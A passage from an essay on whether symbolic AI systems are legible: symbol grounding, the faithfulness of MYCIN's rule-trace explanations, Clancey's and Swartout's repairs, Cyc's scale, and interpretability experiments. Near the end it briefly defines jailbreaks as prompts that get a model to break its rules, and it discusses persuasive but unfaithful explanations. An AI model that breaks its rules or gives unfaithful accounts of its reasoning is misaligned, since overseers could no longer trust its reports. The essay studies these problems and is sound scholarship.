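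Axioms are still useful to a reader. Most shuffled interpretations are bizarre, and a person reading a knowledge base has good reason to prefer an interpretation in which "is Jamaican" refers to a nationality over one in which it refers to an arbitrary pair of men, though that preference comes from the reader rather than the axioms.

### Connecting symbols to the world

The obvious reply is that reference depends on something beyond the sentences: "Bolt" refers to Bolt because people's use of the name traces back to the man himself. Putnam answered that "names refer to whatever causes people to use them" is just one more sentence, and that he could reinterpret the word "causes" along with the rest. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) describes how the philosophers Anthony Brueckner and Michael Devitt responded that causation itself fixes what a word refers to, whatever anyone's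 sentence about causation might mean.

Philosophers still dispute whether Putnam's argument succeeds, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* records that Putnam himself eventually rejected it. For someone inspecting a machine, Brueckner and Devitt's reply seems good enough. The float switch is a piece of hardware, not an axiom, so an inspector can lift the float and watch which symbol appears in the store. A sceptic could still reinterpret the inspector's own words, but that doubt would apply equally to a neural network or a thermometer, so it gives no special reason to distrust symbols.

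Once some symbols have a connection of this kind, axioms can pass their meaning on to other symbols. In Harnad's example, a system that can already recognise horses and stripes needs only the definition "zebra = horse & stripes" to recognise the first zebra it sees. But definitions can't supply the first meanings. Harnad compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

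Harnad was mainly asking how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and he said that AI in general didn't have to solve that problem. Legibility doesn't require solving it either, because a reader only needs to be able to rely on a symbol's English name when predicting what the symbol will do. But names can mislead even then. In Harnad's example, a program that describes visual scenes answers questions about a man on the telephone sensibly, but fails to infer that the phone still exists after he hangs up and leaves the room. Readers who see the word "phone" assume the program contains everything they know about phones, when it may contain very little of it.

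Harnad suggested grounding elementary symbols such as "horse" in learned detectors that recognize horses from sensory input, and he thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning them. If he was right, only part of an AGI built this way would be readable, because a person could read the definition of "zebra" but would have to test the detector behind "horse" like any other neural network. He offered this as a sketch and allowed that other mechanisms might work.

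*Truly Part of You* suggests another way to find symbols whose meaning depends only on their names, which is to delete a piece of knowledge and see whether the system can get it back. Yudkowsky's example is an arithmetic program that stores "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen" and plays it back on request. If someone deletes the line, the program can't recover it until a person types it in again, whereas a program that could add would work it out. In the pump controller, "the sump is full" passes this test because the controller will derive it again from the float switch, but "12 millimetres of rain fell overnight" fails if a person typed it in.

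Yudkowsky concluded that it is dangerous to tell an AI facts it could not learn for itself. This is a problem for anyone who also wants the machine's symbols to have English names. In a pump controller, one person can name a symbol "sump is full" and install the switch that makes the name accurate. Nobody has done both for all the concepts a general intelligence would need, and concepts the machine formed itself would not come with English names.

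### What a label is evidence of

A symbol's name is evidence of what its author meant by it. How much the name reveals about the program depends on whether the author connected the symbol to the right thing and whether anyone has since changed how the program uses it. One can test this by changing the thing in the world to see whether the symbol changes too, then changing the symbol to see whether the program behaves as the name implies. For example, lifting the float over a dry sump would show within a minute that "the sump is full" can be true in the program when the sump is empty.

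An inspector would have to run the same kind of test on a neuron, so Wentworth is right that a label doesn't remove the need for it. But with a label, the inspector already knows what to test for, while someone examining a neuron must first pick a plausible guess from the many things it might respond to. A symbolic AGI with hand-written symbols would have this advantage, but one that learned its own concepts would probably lose most of it, because any English name for those concepts would itself be a guess.

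## Whether MYCIN's explanations gave its actual reasons

Even if every symbol in a program means what its name suggests, people who rely on the program still need to know which rules produced an answer, and why. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, is a good test of whether a rule trace provides this information, because its builders at Stanford spent years on its explanations and one of them then published a detailed critique of what those explanations lacked.

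MYCIN advised doctors on infections. It used backward chaining, working from the goal of recommending a treatment back to questions the doctor could answer, such as whether the patient had ever had surgery. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book about the project, the program asked 20 to 70 questions and processed up to 25 rules between questions.

### How WHY and HOW worked

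The explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the same book, reports that Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question as code in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

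MYCIN could translate its rules into English because the team wrote them all with 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks. For example, the function CONCLUDE took an attribute, a value and a number for the strength of the conclusion. Given IDENTITY, NEISSERIA and 800, MYCIN would print that there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism was Neisseria. The inference engine ran the same stored rules that the translator read, so editing a rule also changed its English version. The English could stop matching what the rule did only if someone changed what a basic function did without updating its template.

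MYCIN also recorded each consultation in a history tree. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying an organism, and showed whether MYCIN had asked the doctor or tried rules. It also showed whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. When a rule needed another fact, finding that fact became a new goal on a branch below. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW by moving down it to find where a fact had come from.

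William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, gives an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article. MYCIN's 23rd question is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times before answering.

| WHY | Goal that MYCIN gives | Rule that it prints |
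|---|---|---|
| First | Find out whether J. Smith is immunosuppressed | Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. |
| Second | Find out whether J. Smith has received corticosteroids | Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. |
| Third | Find out which organisms are causing the infection | Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1). |

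Along with Rule 543, MYCIN shows that it has already established the first three conditions, so the doctor can see that only the one about steroids is in doubt.

The doctor answers no. MYCIN uses Rule 343 to conclude that J. Smith is not immunosuppressed and Rule 395 to conclude that he has not received corticosteroids. Rule 543 therefore fails, and the doctor is not asked about steroids. When the doctor later asks whether MYCIN considered them, the output states that the fourth condition of Rule 543 was already false. When the doctor asks how this was determined, the output cites Rule 395 and question 23.

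### Faithfulness to the computation

Everything in that exchange was true of the program. MYCIN printed the rules its engine had used and took the order of the goals from a record it made as it ran.

MYCIN's answers about its engine had a weaker basis, because they relied on what programmers had built into the explanation routines and not on the engine's code. Scott and colleagues call these routines "specialists", and each could answer one type of question.

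Suppose a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN's specialist for that type of question looks for rules that could have concluded that the organism was streptococcus. In the published example, it finds only Rule 033 and reports that MYCIN never tried the rule because one of its conditions, that the organism is a coccus (round), was already false.

"Never tried" describes what the engine did. Before working through a rule, the engine checked whether any of the rule's conditions was already false. *Additional Knowledge Structures* describes this preview as buried in the engine's code, where neither users nor other parts of the system could examine it. The specialist's answer was correct because its programmer knew how the engine behaved. If a colleague had later removed the preview without updating the specialist, doctors might have kept reading the same sentence after it stopped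 being true.

Clancey's long critique gives no example of MYCIN citing a rule it hadn't used. The team examined MYCIN's inadequate answers and traced one large group of problems to the program's lack of information about why its rules were correct. Other errors came from the way MYCIN handled questions. It didn't keep track of the dialogue, so a doctor had to spell out each question in full. The team also found simple questions that could mean four or five different things.

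MYCIN's explanations were therefore faithful to its rules by construction, but faithful to its engine only as long as programmers kept the specialists up to date. This conclusion is about a system that people built and used, though it relies on the builders' own descriptions.

### Why a rule is true

For his doctoral thesis, Clancey (1979) built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, on the theory that rules clear enough to explain advice to doctors would also be clear to students. The team was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. Doctors already knew most of the medicine in the rules and only needed reminding of it, but students wanted to know why a rule was correct.

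Clancey had run into the same problem when he was new to the project. One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He understood all the words but not why the rule was right. The drug is deposited in developing bones, which permanently blackens the teeth, and doctors consider that an undesirable change to the body. MYCIN contained none of these steps, so a doctor who typed WHY would get only the rule and the goal it served.

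A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection might kill a child, stained teeth matter much less, and the doctor may prescribe tetracycline anyway. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by the fungus Coccidioides. People normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can work that out. A rule that linked the disease to travel would have failed, and a faithful trace of the rule would not have included the reason behind it.

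MYCIN never reasoned about teeth or winds, so its explanations did not conceal its reasons here. The experts whose rules it used mostly didn't reason about them either. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often couldn't, and they answered so slowly that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. The team had also deliberately left out intermediate steps. If A led to E through B, C and D, they often wrote a single rule from A to E, unless the intermediate steps would improve MYCIN's advice or make it easier for clinicians to understand.

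Adding the missing causes would have meant deciding where to stop, which depends on the reader. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. A false explanation may also satisfy readers. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited that account, but Clancey thought it was still a useful way to remember the rule.

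### Strategy hidden in the order

MYCIN also could not explain why it did things in the order it did. Rule 535 joins five conditions with "and": the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN checked them in order, so the age condition stopped it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Swapping the last two conditions would not have changed the rule's logical meaning, but MYCIN might then have asked about alcoholism first.

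The first three conditions also set the order of diagnosis. Because many rules began with the same conditions, MYCIN would settle whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then look for particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible plan, but no rule stated it, so a doctor who asked why MYCIN considered meningitis before bacteria could not have got an answer. Clancey had to reconstruct the plan by drawing a diagram of the goals and working out the order in which the engine would settle them.

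Rules 343 and 395 may belong here too. The trace correctly presented them as medical inferences. But Clancey notes that the negative form of similar rules, such as one inferring that a patient who has had no surgery has had no cardiac surgery, was useful to the procedure. One general question could make several specific ones unnecessary. The trace in J. Smith's case shows this reduction in questions but doesn't identify it as the rules' purpose.

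The order of the rules, by contrast, had no plan behind it. When several rules bore on the same goal, the engine tried them by number, which was the order in which people had entered them. The report version of *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the only reason could be that somebody had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns, and a doctor might take that sequence for a line of thought.

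The order of the rules probably did little damage to MYCIN's advice, since the engine tried all the relevant ones anyway. But the early hope for legible AI included seeing why the engine tried one rule before another. In MYCIN, the reason was sometimes an unstated medical plan and sometimes an accident of data entry, and the trace did not show which.

### What the numbers and names had absorbed

Rule 543 gives E. coli a certainty factor of 0.4. Clancey found that the certainty factors in causal rules, though they look like probabilities, generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement of benefits and drawbacks. They also reflected how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

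Suppose one organism causes 10 per cent of a certain type of infection and is quickly fatal without treatment, while another causes 40 per cent and is mild. A rule's author who wanted to make sure doctors treated the first might give both a certainty factor of 0.4. MYCIN would then print the same sentence about each. The explanation would give the exact number the engine had used, but a reader would still not know how likely either organism was.

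Names could change their meaning, as "the sump is full" did in the imaginary pump controller. MYCIN's concept of "significance" grew to cover both evidence of infection and uncontaminated cultures, as rule writers linked new data to whichever existing concept produced the effect they wanted. Clancey called this "concept broadening". The program's performance didn't suffer, but its rules became harder to understand and modify.

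### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted what was missing into three kinds of knowledge. The table applies them to Rule 543, which links steroids to certain bacteria.

| Kind | What it covers | For Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The plan for deciding what to consider next | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses. |
| Structure | The categories that connect the plan to medical facts | Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host. These bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis. |
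| Support | The reason the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. |

The structural gaps in MYCIN's knowledge base were especially odd. For example, it never explicitly stated that E. coli is a bacterium. The rules worked without that fact, and readers might never notice it was missing because they would supply it automatically.

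Support knowledge was also the easiest of the three to add after the fact. Clancey described a program that took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated their conditions as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient vulnerable to infection. This explanation makes sense, but MYCIN had not used any of it to reach a diagnosis.

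### Repairs and their price

Davis had already tried to make MYCIN's strategy explicit with meta-rules, rules about the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules mentioning one family of bacteria before rules mentioning another. But it left out the principle behind that order, which was to consider common causes first.

Clancey addressed this with NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN whose meta-rules stated such principles in general terms. Under one meta-rule, the program pursued unusual causes if there were any. For bacterial meningitis, it would look up which organisms were labelled "unusual causes" and consider each in turn. This made both the plan and the medical categories explicit.

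To untangle the old rules, the team had to spend many hours consulting the people who had written them. The new system, NEOMYCIN, was also harder to explain by the old method of translating rules into English. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that this was not enough to produce useful explanations, because the meta-rules guiding the system were so general. The order of the meta-rules partly expressed a strategy that the program still didn't state, and was partly arbitrary because the team had no theory to justify a better one.

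Swartout took a different approach with the Digitalis Advisor, a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. An earlier version produced explanations directly from its code, which guaranteed that they matched what it did. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) shows that these explanations could still be unhelpful. When asked how it had allowed for a thyroid condition, the program listed each step, including several that only updated its internal records. It reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 but could not explain why the condition called for a lower dose.

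In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the advisor and asked questions aloud. Some wanted to know how it calculated something, which they could learn from a translation of the code. Others wanted to know why its advice was reasonable. The program had no information about that, because its programmer had used the relevant medical knowledge to write the code but had not recorded it there.

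Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisor and recorded how it derived each part. It was given a set of medical facts and a set of general principles about what to do. One principle was that if a finding makes a drug more dangerous, the advisor should check for that finding and reduce the dose if the patient has it. XPLAIN searched its facts for findings that make digitalis more dangerous and found two, high calcium and low potassium. It wrote a check for each and saved the facts that had led to it.

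When the finished advisor asked for a patient's potassium level, the doctor could type "why?" and learn that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which may cause a fatal rhythm. This justification is more faithful than one added afterwards, because the code was generated from those facts. It explains why the program has that step, though the program doesn't reason about pacemakers when it runs.

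The drawback is that somebody must know enough to make a computer write the program. Swartout re-created major portions of one advisor for one drug, and he set aside several hard problems of automatic programming, such as recovering from dead ends. Where the advisor needed a numerical weight, XPLAIN asked the developer for one, so the record contained no justification for the number. People also supplied the facts in its first store, and the record contained no reasons for those facts.

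The third repair deliberately gave up some faithfulness. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that most explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited a system's maintainers far better than its users. In their approach, a separate process constructs an explanation for the user instead of replaying the line of reasoning. This explanation can be much easier to follow, and it may well be good medicine or good engineering, but one has to check whether it reports what produced the answer, as with the reasoning that language models write out.

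### What convinced users

The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered high-quality explanation the most important requirement for a clinical consultation program. The result doesn't show which type of explanation they would have found convincing.

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) describes a laboratory study in which 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification of its conclusions, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system the most.

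The doctoral dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that justifications affected nearly everything users thought of a system, including how easy they found it to use, even though justifications don't change ease of use. Having to press even a single key to see an explanation might affect whether people looked at it.

These studies measured acceptance, so they don't show that users became better at telling good advice from bad, and Ye and Johnson's sample was small. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields where decisions have serious consequences and people can't readily check whether they are correct. A persuasive but unfaithful justification would do the most harm in those fields, and the trace, MYCIN's most faithful form of explanation, was not the most persuasive.

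### Whether there was a true reason to recover

Ten years after his critique, Clancey had changed his mind about what the missing justifications were. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he and his colleagues had thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now regarded it as a design rationale, an account of why people had chosen the rule, given the problems they had found in using an earlier one. As circumstances change, people can find any number of arguments for or against the same rule. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

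Clancey still defended the division into strategy, structure and support, but he had become more doubtful about how much it could achieve. He now thought that concepts would inevitably broaden as people added to a knowledge base, however carefully they designed it. He also saw a drawback in spelling out the reasons for a strategy. A program can follow a plain instruction to ask general questions first in any case, but if it has the reasons instead, such as that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, it needs more data and may fail to apply the strategy where it would have helped. Clancey also endorsed the view that whether a system is a "glass box" depends partly on how its design fits the practices of the people using it.

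Clancey's later view may go too far for the tetracycline rule. Tetracycline stains children's teeth whatever the rule's author intended, and a doctor who learns this has learned a fact about the drug. The view fits the certainty factors better. If an author chose 0.4 partly from the evidence and partly out of caution, only the author could have explained the choice, and might not have been able to a year later.

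MYCIN's trace was therefore a badly incomplete account of why its rules were right or why it used them in the order it did. XPLAIN kept some of the reasons that MYCIN left out, so the gap was not inherent in symbolic programs. But XPLAIN could do this only because people had first written down the medical knowledge from which it derived the code. It is a conjecture that anyone could do the same for all the rules of a general intelligence. Without such a record, a reader might see every rule that led to a decision in the system's trace and still be unable to tell which of those rules no longer made sense.

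## Whether a person can still read a system with millions of rules

MYCIN had roughly 500 rules, few enough for Clancey to keep a printout of them all. A general intelligence would presumably need far more, and the early hope depended partly on the symbols and the trace staying readable as the system grew. MIRI asked in 2013 what happens to transparency at 100,000 rules and left the question open. People have since built a symbolic system much larger than that, which provides part of the answer.

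### Reading the whole and reading the parts

The answer depends on what "transparent" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three meanings.

- **Simulatability** means that a person can take in the entire model at once. Given the inputs, they could work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
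- **Algorithmic transparency** means that people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, for instance because they can prove that training will always arrive at the same solution.

Lipton was writing about models that learn from data. A hand-written knowledge base has no learning algorithm, and the nearest equivalent is its inference engine.

Anyone can simulate the three-rule pump controller. With a million more rules of the same kind, each rule would be just as easy to read, but nobody could work through them all. Adding enough rules therefore destroys simulatability but can leave decomposability intact. Lipton admitted that the "reasonable time" allowed for working through a model is subjective, but he thought human capacity was so limited that the exact threshold mattered little. He concluded that rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that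 an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

He also noticed that a model can be enormous even if each of its decisions is short. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2^20, or about a million, possible endings. A person could follow any one decision through its 20 questions in a few minutes but could not study all the endings. A large symbolic system would be most legible if it also reached each conclusion in a few steps, however many rules it stored.

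Decomposability has a weakness, because the meaning of one part may depend on which other parts are present. Lipton's example is a model that predicts flu. Its weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Someone who read only that weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

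### From hundreds of rules to millions

XCON was one of the best-known commercial expert systems of the 1980s. John McDermott designed it to check customers' orders for computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, add any missing parts and work out where each component should go. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules every working day, and anyone who had read the whole program would have been out of date on about half of it a year later. XCON performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to change.

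Cyc is about four thousand times larger. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down common sense, and his progress report *CYC* (1995) put it at about a million hand-made axioms after a person-century of work. Cycorp's marketing overview, *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), reports more than 25 million rules and assertions. The table shows how long a person would need to read each system at ten seconds per item.

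| System | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | roughly 500 rules | under an hour and a half |
| XCON, 1987 | 6,200 rules | 17 hours |
| Cyc, 2021 | 25 million rules and assertions | 69,000 hours |

At ten seconds per assertion and 2,000 working hours a year, reading Cyc would take about 35 years. Ten seconds is optimistic, since Cycorp says building Cyc took more than 2,000 person-years, an average of about ten minutes per assertion.

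Thirty-five people could split the reading and finish in a year. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff checked each axiom by hand for correctness, generality and the right context before entering it. By that account, at least one person has read each assertion in Cyc, though no one person has read them all.

Dividing the reading among many people doesn't show any of them how the assertions combine. The assertions form about 300 trillion pairs. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone who has read only one assertion in a pair may not realise that the other matters. Lenat and Marcus also report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

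Cyc's builders worked hard to keep the number of rules down. They would have needed on the order of 100 million rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Instead, they connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups are assumed not to overlap unless one contains the other. This saves a reader as much work as it saved the builders. The 25 million assertions remained after many reductions of this kind.

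Cyc's assertions weren't enough for general intelligence. In *Obituary for Cyc*, a critical history, Liu (2025) puts the final cost at $200 million for about 30 million assertions and concludes that the project failed because Cyc never reached the stage of learning for itself. Nobody knows how many assertions a symbolic AGI would have needed.

### What a reader of Cyc would have to know

Many of Cyc's assertions are clear on their own. One rule is that restricting the flow in a pipe raises the pressure upstream. Cycorp used it to reason about oil pipelines, blood vessels, traffic and drinking straws. But a person who came across the rule among facts about plumbing might not expect it to affect a conclusion about traffic.

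Other assertions make sense only in context. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, and each one supplies assumptions that the assertions inside it leave out. Jedi exist in the context for *Star Wars* but not in the one for the real world, and an assertion in the context for 2023 doesn't mention the year. Leaving out these assumptions makes each assertion shorter and the reasoning faster, but readers have to know which context an assertion belongs to and what that context assumes. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied a version of Cyc released to researchers, found in 2010 that even a trained specialist could easily take several minutes to choose the right context for a new assertion.

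Nearly all of Cyc's rules also have exceptions. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc has an argument that he speaks Spanish at home, because most Spaniards do, and a more specific argument that he speaks Basque, because (in this example) most residents of Vitoria do. It follows the more specific one. Someone who had read only the rule about Spaniards would therefore be wrong about Fred, even if they understood that rule perfectly.

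The inference engine is a bigger difficulty. People write Cyc's assertions in CycL, a formal language about as expressive as English. A general theorem prover, which can apply any of the assertions directly, could in principle reason from them, but it was far too slow. Lenat noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team quietly turned it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

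Cyc instead relies on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, many with their own way of storing the knowledge they use. One answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking them up in a table it worked out in advance, rather than chaining together assertions that Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States and so on. Another balances chemical equations using a special notation. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, its engineers often ask human experts what shortcut they would take and then write another reasoner.

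A person who reads the CycL reads the official version of Cyc's knowledge, but much of the reasoning runs on faster copies. To understand how Cyc reaches its answers, that person would also need to understand the reasoners and the rules for choosing among them. Cyc provides some of the best evidence available about large symbolic systems, because its builders cared a great deal about explanation and still had to move much of the reasoning out of its most readable form to make it fast enough. It doesn't prove that every design would have to do the same.

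Cyc's reasoning traces held up better than its general theorem prover. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc can produce a complete record of each argument for or against an answer, including the source of every fact and rule in it. In their example, Cyc has to work out whether a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules include that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes a person happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc can combine these with a few other rules to build an argument that the parent is smiling, and a person can read that argument from beginning to end.

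Cyc's real arguments often run to a hundred steps, which creates a problem that careful reading won't solve. Suppose an argument relies on 100 rules, each of which holds 99 per cent of the time, and that their exceptions are independent. The chance that every rule holds in a given case is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

An auditor could read all 100 rules and sensibly agree with each one, even though the argument probably has a false premise. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can lead to errors.

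Nearly all of this comes from people who built Cyc or sold it. Liu describes Cycorp as secretive and insular, and outsiders have had little chance to find out how well they could follow Cyc's traces.

### Experiments on small "interpretable" models

The experimental evidence is better for models small enough to fit on a page. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that the path through a decision tree can contain much that is irrelevant to the decision. Decision trees are the standard example of an interpretable model because that path seems to give the reason for the decision.

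A tree for the pump might first check whether it rained overnight. Whatever the result, it then checks whether the float is up, and runs the pump if so. On a wet morning when the pump runs, the path is "it rained, and the float is up", although the float alone determines the decision. Izza and colleagues proved that a path can be longer than a sufficient reason by any amount. They also tested trees that standard tools had learned from a wide range of public datasets, and found that most of the trees had some paths with conditions the decision didn't need. A path accurately records what the tree checked, but a reader may draw the wrong conclusion about which conditions mattered.

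*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments on whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see how it weighted them. Every version made the same predictions.

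People who saw a clear model with two inputs were better at working out what it would predict, so in Lipton's terms it was easier to simulate. But they didn't follow its advice more closely. Contrary to what advocates of transparency would expect, people who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not professional auditors, and a trained inspector with more time might well do better, but even the larger of these models had only eight inputs.

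The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that people often wrongly assume that a more accurate model must be harder to understand. One of her example models predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts have used.

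The experiments don't refute her, because a defendant can still check whether the court has his age right and object to a rule that penalises young men, neither of which is easy with a secret formula. Even if people often miss a clear model's mistakes, they have a better chance of proving one when they suspect it. But her example is readable because it is tiny, which is possible because a few well-chosen facts about a person contain most of the information useful for the prediction. That seems to be true of many high-stakes decisions, but there is no reason to expect it of everything a general intelligence would have to know.

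### Checking a proof without understanding it

People can sometimes be sure that a claim is true without being able to read the reasons for it. One example comes from the problem of colouring each whole number from 1 up to some limit red or blue, so that no three numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5², all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards.

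There are about 10^2355 ways to colour the first 7,825 numbers, far too many to try one by one. The researchers used a program that rules out huge groups of colourings at once, and ran it on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and they verified it with another program. If each byte were a letter, a person reading 1,000 letters a minute without a break would need about 380,000 years to read it. Even then, they probably wouldn't know why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number.

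AI systems now write mathematical proofs too, some of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A machine-written proof in ordinary prose may contain unnoticed errors. A mathematician can accept a Lean proof before understanding it, but somebody still has to read the theorem's formal statement and confirm that it matches the intended one.

A symbolic AGI could therefore have been verifiable without being legible. If a machine had proved a claim about the AGI's program, people would have needed to understand the claim and trust the proof checker, but not to read the proof or most of the program. Yudkowsky's chip-makers work in much the same way. So size is a much smaller problem for his version of the hope than for the common view that people could inspect a logic-based system and see what it was doing. It might still have been impossible to find such proofs for an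 AGI.

### Search tools and better interfaces

Defenders of large knowledge bases can reply that people don't need to read every rule, just as they don't read every book in a library. They can look up what they need, and software could help them find the few rules that matter to a particular question.

Cyc has tools of this kind. One of them shows the user existing knowledge that seems to contradict a new assertion. Cycorp's overview describes how Cyc turns arguments of up to 1,000 steps into English, picks out the few key steps and lets the user ask for more detail about any of them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version for the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask in plain English for patients who had developed an infection after a certain heart operation. The system was supposed to find them and give a clear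 chain of reasoning for choosing each one.

Such tools would restore a good deal of legibility. A doctor who wants to know why the system chose one patient doesn't need the other 25 million assertions, just as a person following a decision tree can ignore the branches not taken. Software can also remove redundant conditions from an explanation, which readers do badly. Izza and colleagues gave an efficient method for reducing a tree's path to a set of conditions that is enough for the decision but would not be if any were removed.

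But a summary that shows five of 1,000 steps depends on which five the software chooses. The user can open any step, but has to suspect a problem there first. Reading all 1,000 steps behind a single conclusion would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each.

Search also works best for people who know what they are looking for. An inspector worried about flooding can find every rule that mentions the pump. Searching for a dangerous assumption that nobody has thought of is much harder, and reading a random sample would not help much. Suppose 25 of Cyc's 25 million assertions were dangerous. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would spend about 28 hours and have roughly a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one dangerous assertion. The sample would give a fair estimate of the assertions' average accuracy, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the system, but it would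 tell an inspector very little about rare, catastrophic mistakes.

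## Whether knowledge the system learned for itself would have stayed readable

Cyc's staff wrote its millions of assertions by hand, and it still did not become a general intelligence. A symbolic AGI would almost certainly have had to learn most of what it knew, and nobody would have checked each piece before the system stored it.

In August 2025 Byrnes put the problem as a dilemma. He had been confused by a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky discussed the prospects of ordinary people securing the billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers in systems like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Securing them meant protecting against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky thought using all those numbers was a bad decision rather than inevitable. He asked whether "tires are usually black" would be in the source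 code as a way of asking what the better alternative could have been.

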